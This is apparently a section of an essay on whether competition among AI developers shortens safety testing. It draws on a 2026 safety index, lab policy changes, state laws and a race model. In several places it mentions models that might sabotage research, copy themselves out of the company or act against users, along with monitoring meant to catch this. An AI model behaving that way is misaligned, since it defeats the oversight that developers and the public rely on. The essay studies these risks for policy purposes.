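In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models (Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). These people knew how much time they had, but may not have known why OpenAI's leaders had shortened it.

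OpenAI updated its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, shortly after the report. The new version relied on automated tests backed by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Shorter testing need not be worse if software can do in hours what once took people weeks.

The most detailed comparison of developers since then is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, gathered public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company. The table covers the five companies with published safety frameworks.

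| Company and model | Longest access for an outside tester | Outside tests finished before wide internal use? | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 3 weeks | No | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated | C+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Not stated | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not stated | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | D- |

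Two to three weeks was the longest access that any outside group had, while the days the newspaper reported in 2025 were some of the shortest, so the difference does not show that access improved. OpenAI had improved in other ways. The institute ranked it first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and used many outside groups.

Some slow tests have become rarer, including human uplift trials, in which researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI model's help. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI hasn't mentioned a randomized one since GPT-5. The index found none for the nine flagship models it examined.

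Automation can't explain this, because learning a laboratory procedure takes people as long as it always has. But a developer might reasonably skip the trial for a small upgrade, and the index doesn't show that any company skipped one because of a rival.

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise.

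Apollo's project was to examine whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would catch them. By December 4, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might now be unable to reach a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The project lasts four months, far longer than the outside tests of GPT-5.5, so the limit here was access rather than time.

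### Missing reports

A safety report lets outsiders see what a developer tested before release. If the report appears weeks after the release, or never, they can't tell whether the developer tested thoroughly or rushed.

The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives few details of Google DeepMind's safety evaluations and refers readers to a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it didn't count the newer model as a new flagship under its safety framework. The card also didn't mention that Google had made what it called "very minor" changes after the final tests. These choices may be harmless, but a developer that releases frequent upgrades could use the same reasoning to avoid a full report on most of them.

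Other companies disclose less. The institute found no public mention of outside safety tests before the release of the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests. A lack of disclosure doesn't prove that a company rushed, since it may never have planned to publish anything.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The report must include the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York and Illinois have similar rules. A developer can still comply by reporting that outside evaluators did very little testing.

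### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

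Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that some of its promises made sense only if other companies matched them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to promise this alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

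This is the clearest evidence that rivals affect developers' safety rules, because the company cited its rivals as the reason. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier promises to pause.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change by someone at the company, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. A critic replying to the post called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". Anthropic has also added some oversight. Since April, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers (Anthropic).

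Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The 2013 model supports part of this argument. In a race between two teams that don't know their capabilities, with µ and e both at 1, if one team publicly commits to complete safety, the other can win while cutting fewer corners, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The risk of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent, and the careful team still wins a third of the time.

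With five teams, though, the other four keep racing each other. One team's promise lowers the risk only from 80 to about 75 percent, and that team almost never wins. The promise could make the world less safe only if the careful team did some good by staying in the race, for instance through its safety research. The model leaves out any such benefit.

Conditional promises aren't always a sign of a race to the bottom. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms hold back only because their rivals do too. But OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival is less careful. It gives rivals no reason to be more careful, because it doesn't commit OpenAI to tightening its own rules if they tighten theirs.

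Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, agreeing to common safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, though the audits could still lead to more careful testing.

### Holding a model back

Developers don't always release models as soon as they can. OpenAI delayed Astra and scrapped another model during intense competition. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and then publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

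Staged release limits who can misuse a model while testing continues, but it offers less protection against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely when outside testers finished their work on it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that internal use becomes a risk in itself as models get better at hacking, because a model might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. OpenAI says it monitors its internal coding agents for such behaviour. A company that uses AI to build its next AI also has a competitive reason to start using a new model internally as early as possible.

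### Is this the same trade as in protein structures?

Hill and Stein measured the quality of finished protein structures, so they could show that the contested ones were worse. For AI, we mostly know only how long the testing took and which tests a company reported. Testing can get shorter without becoming less careful if the tests have improved enough to make up for the lost time.

Suppose six months of testing used to catch 90 percent of a model's serious faults, with each week catching the same fraction of those still hidden. If testing became 26 times faster, a single week would catch 90 percent. If it became only ten times faster, a week would catch 59 percent. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which case is more realistic. Newer models can also do more, so there is more to test.

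To compare developers, researchers need a common measure of how carefully they test. An outside group could plant hidden faults in copies of a model, such as a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of code, and count how many the developer's usual tests catch in the usual time. If a company had made its tests faster without making them less thorough, they would catch as many faults as before.

Current rules won't provide such a measure. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor will check whether a company met the law's requirements for its own safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes California's law as a way to gather evidence for future policy and recommends strengthening the state's capacity to assess models. *This is how evaluators test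 if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of independent testing and the independence of the testers.

Dates would be easier to standardize. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait at least ten days before using it internally for anything except safety testing. The wait could later rise to 90 days. Researchers could then compare the length of testing across companies, but not its quality.

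Researchers would also have to measure how much competition developers think they face. Crystallographers greatly overestimated their risk of being scooped, and AI executives may misjudge their rivals too. Before each launch, the people who choose the date could record how likely they think a rival is to release a similar model within a month, and how many customers they would expect to lose if that happened. An auditor could keep the answers sealed until they were no longer commercially sensitive.

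A comparison group outside the race is the hardest thing to find. Structural biology has one in the structural genomics groups, which have little reason to hurry. No public laboratory outside the race builds models as powerful as the leading companies' models. A university's smaller model would need less testing anyway, so comparing it with a company's model would reveal little about the effect of haste.

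Comparing the companies with one another isn't enough to show whether racing makes them cut safety testing. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the three leading companies had the best grades for risk assessment, and those further behind had worse ones. That would fit the 2013 model, which predicts that weaker teams take fewer precautions when each team knows only its own capability. But the leaders also have more money, larger safety teams and more public scrutiny, any of which could explain their better grades.

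A more informative study would compare launches by the same company at times when it feared its rivals more and less. Collecting enough launches would take a long time, though. Nine companies that each released four major models a year would provide only 36 launches a year, whereas Hill and Stein had more than 16,000 structures to study.
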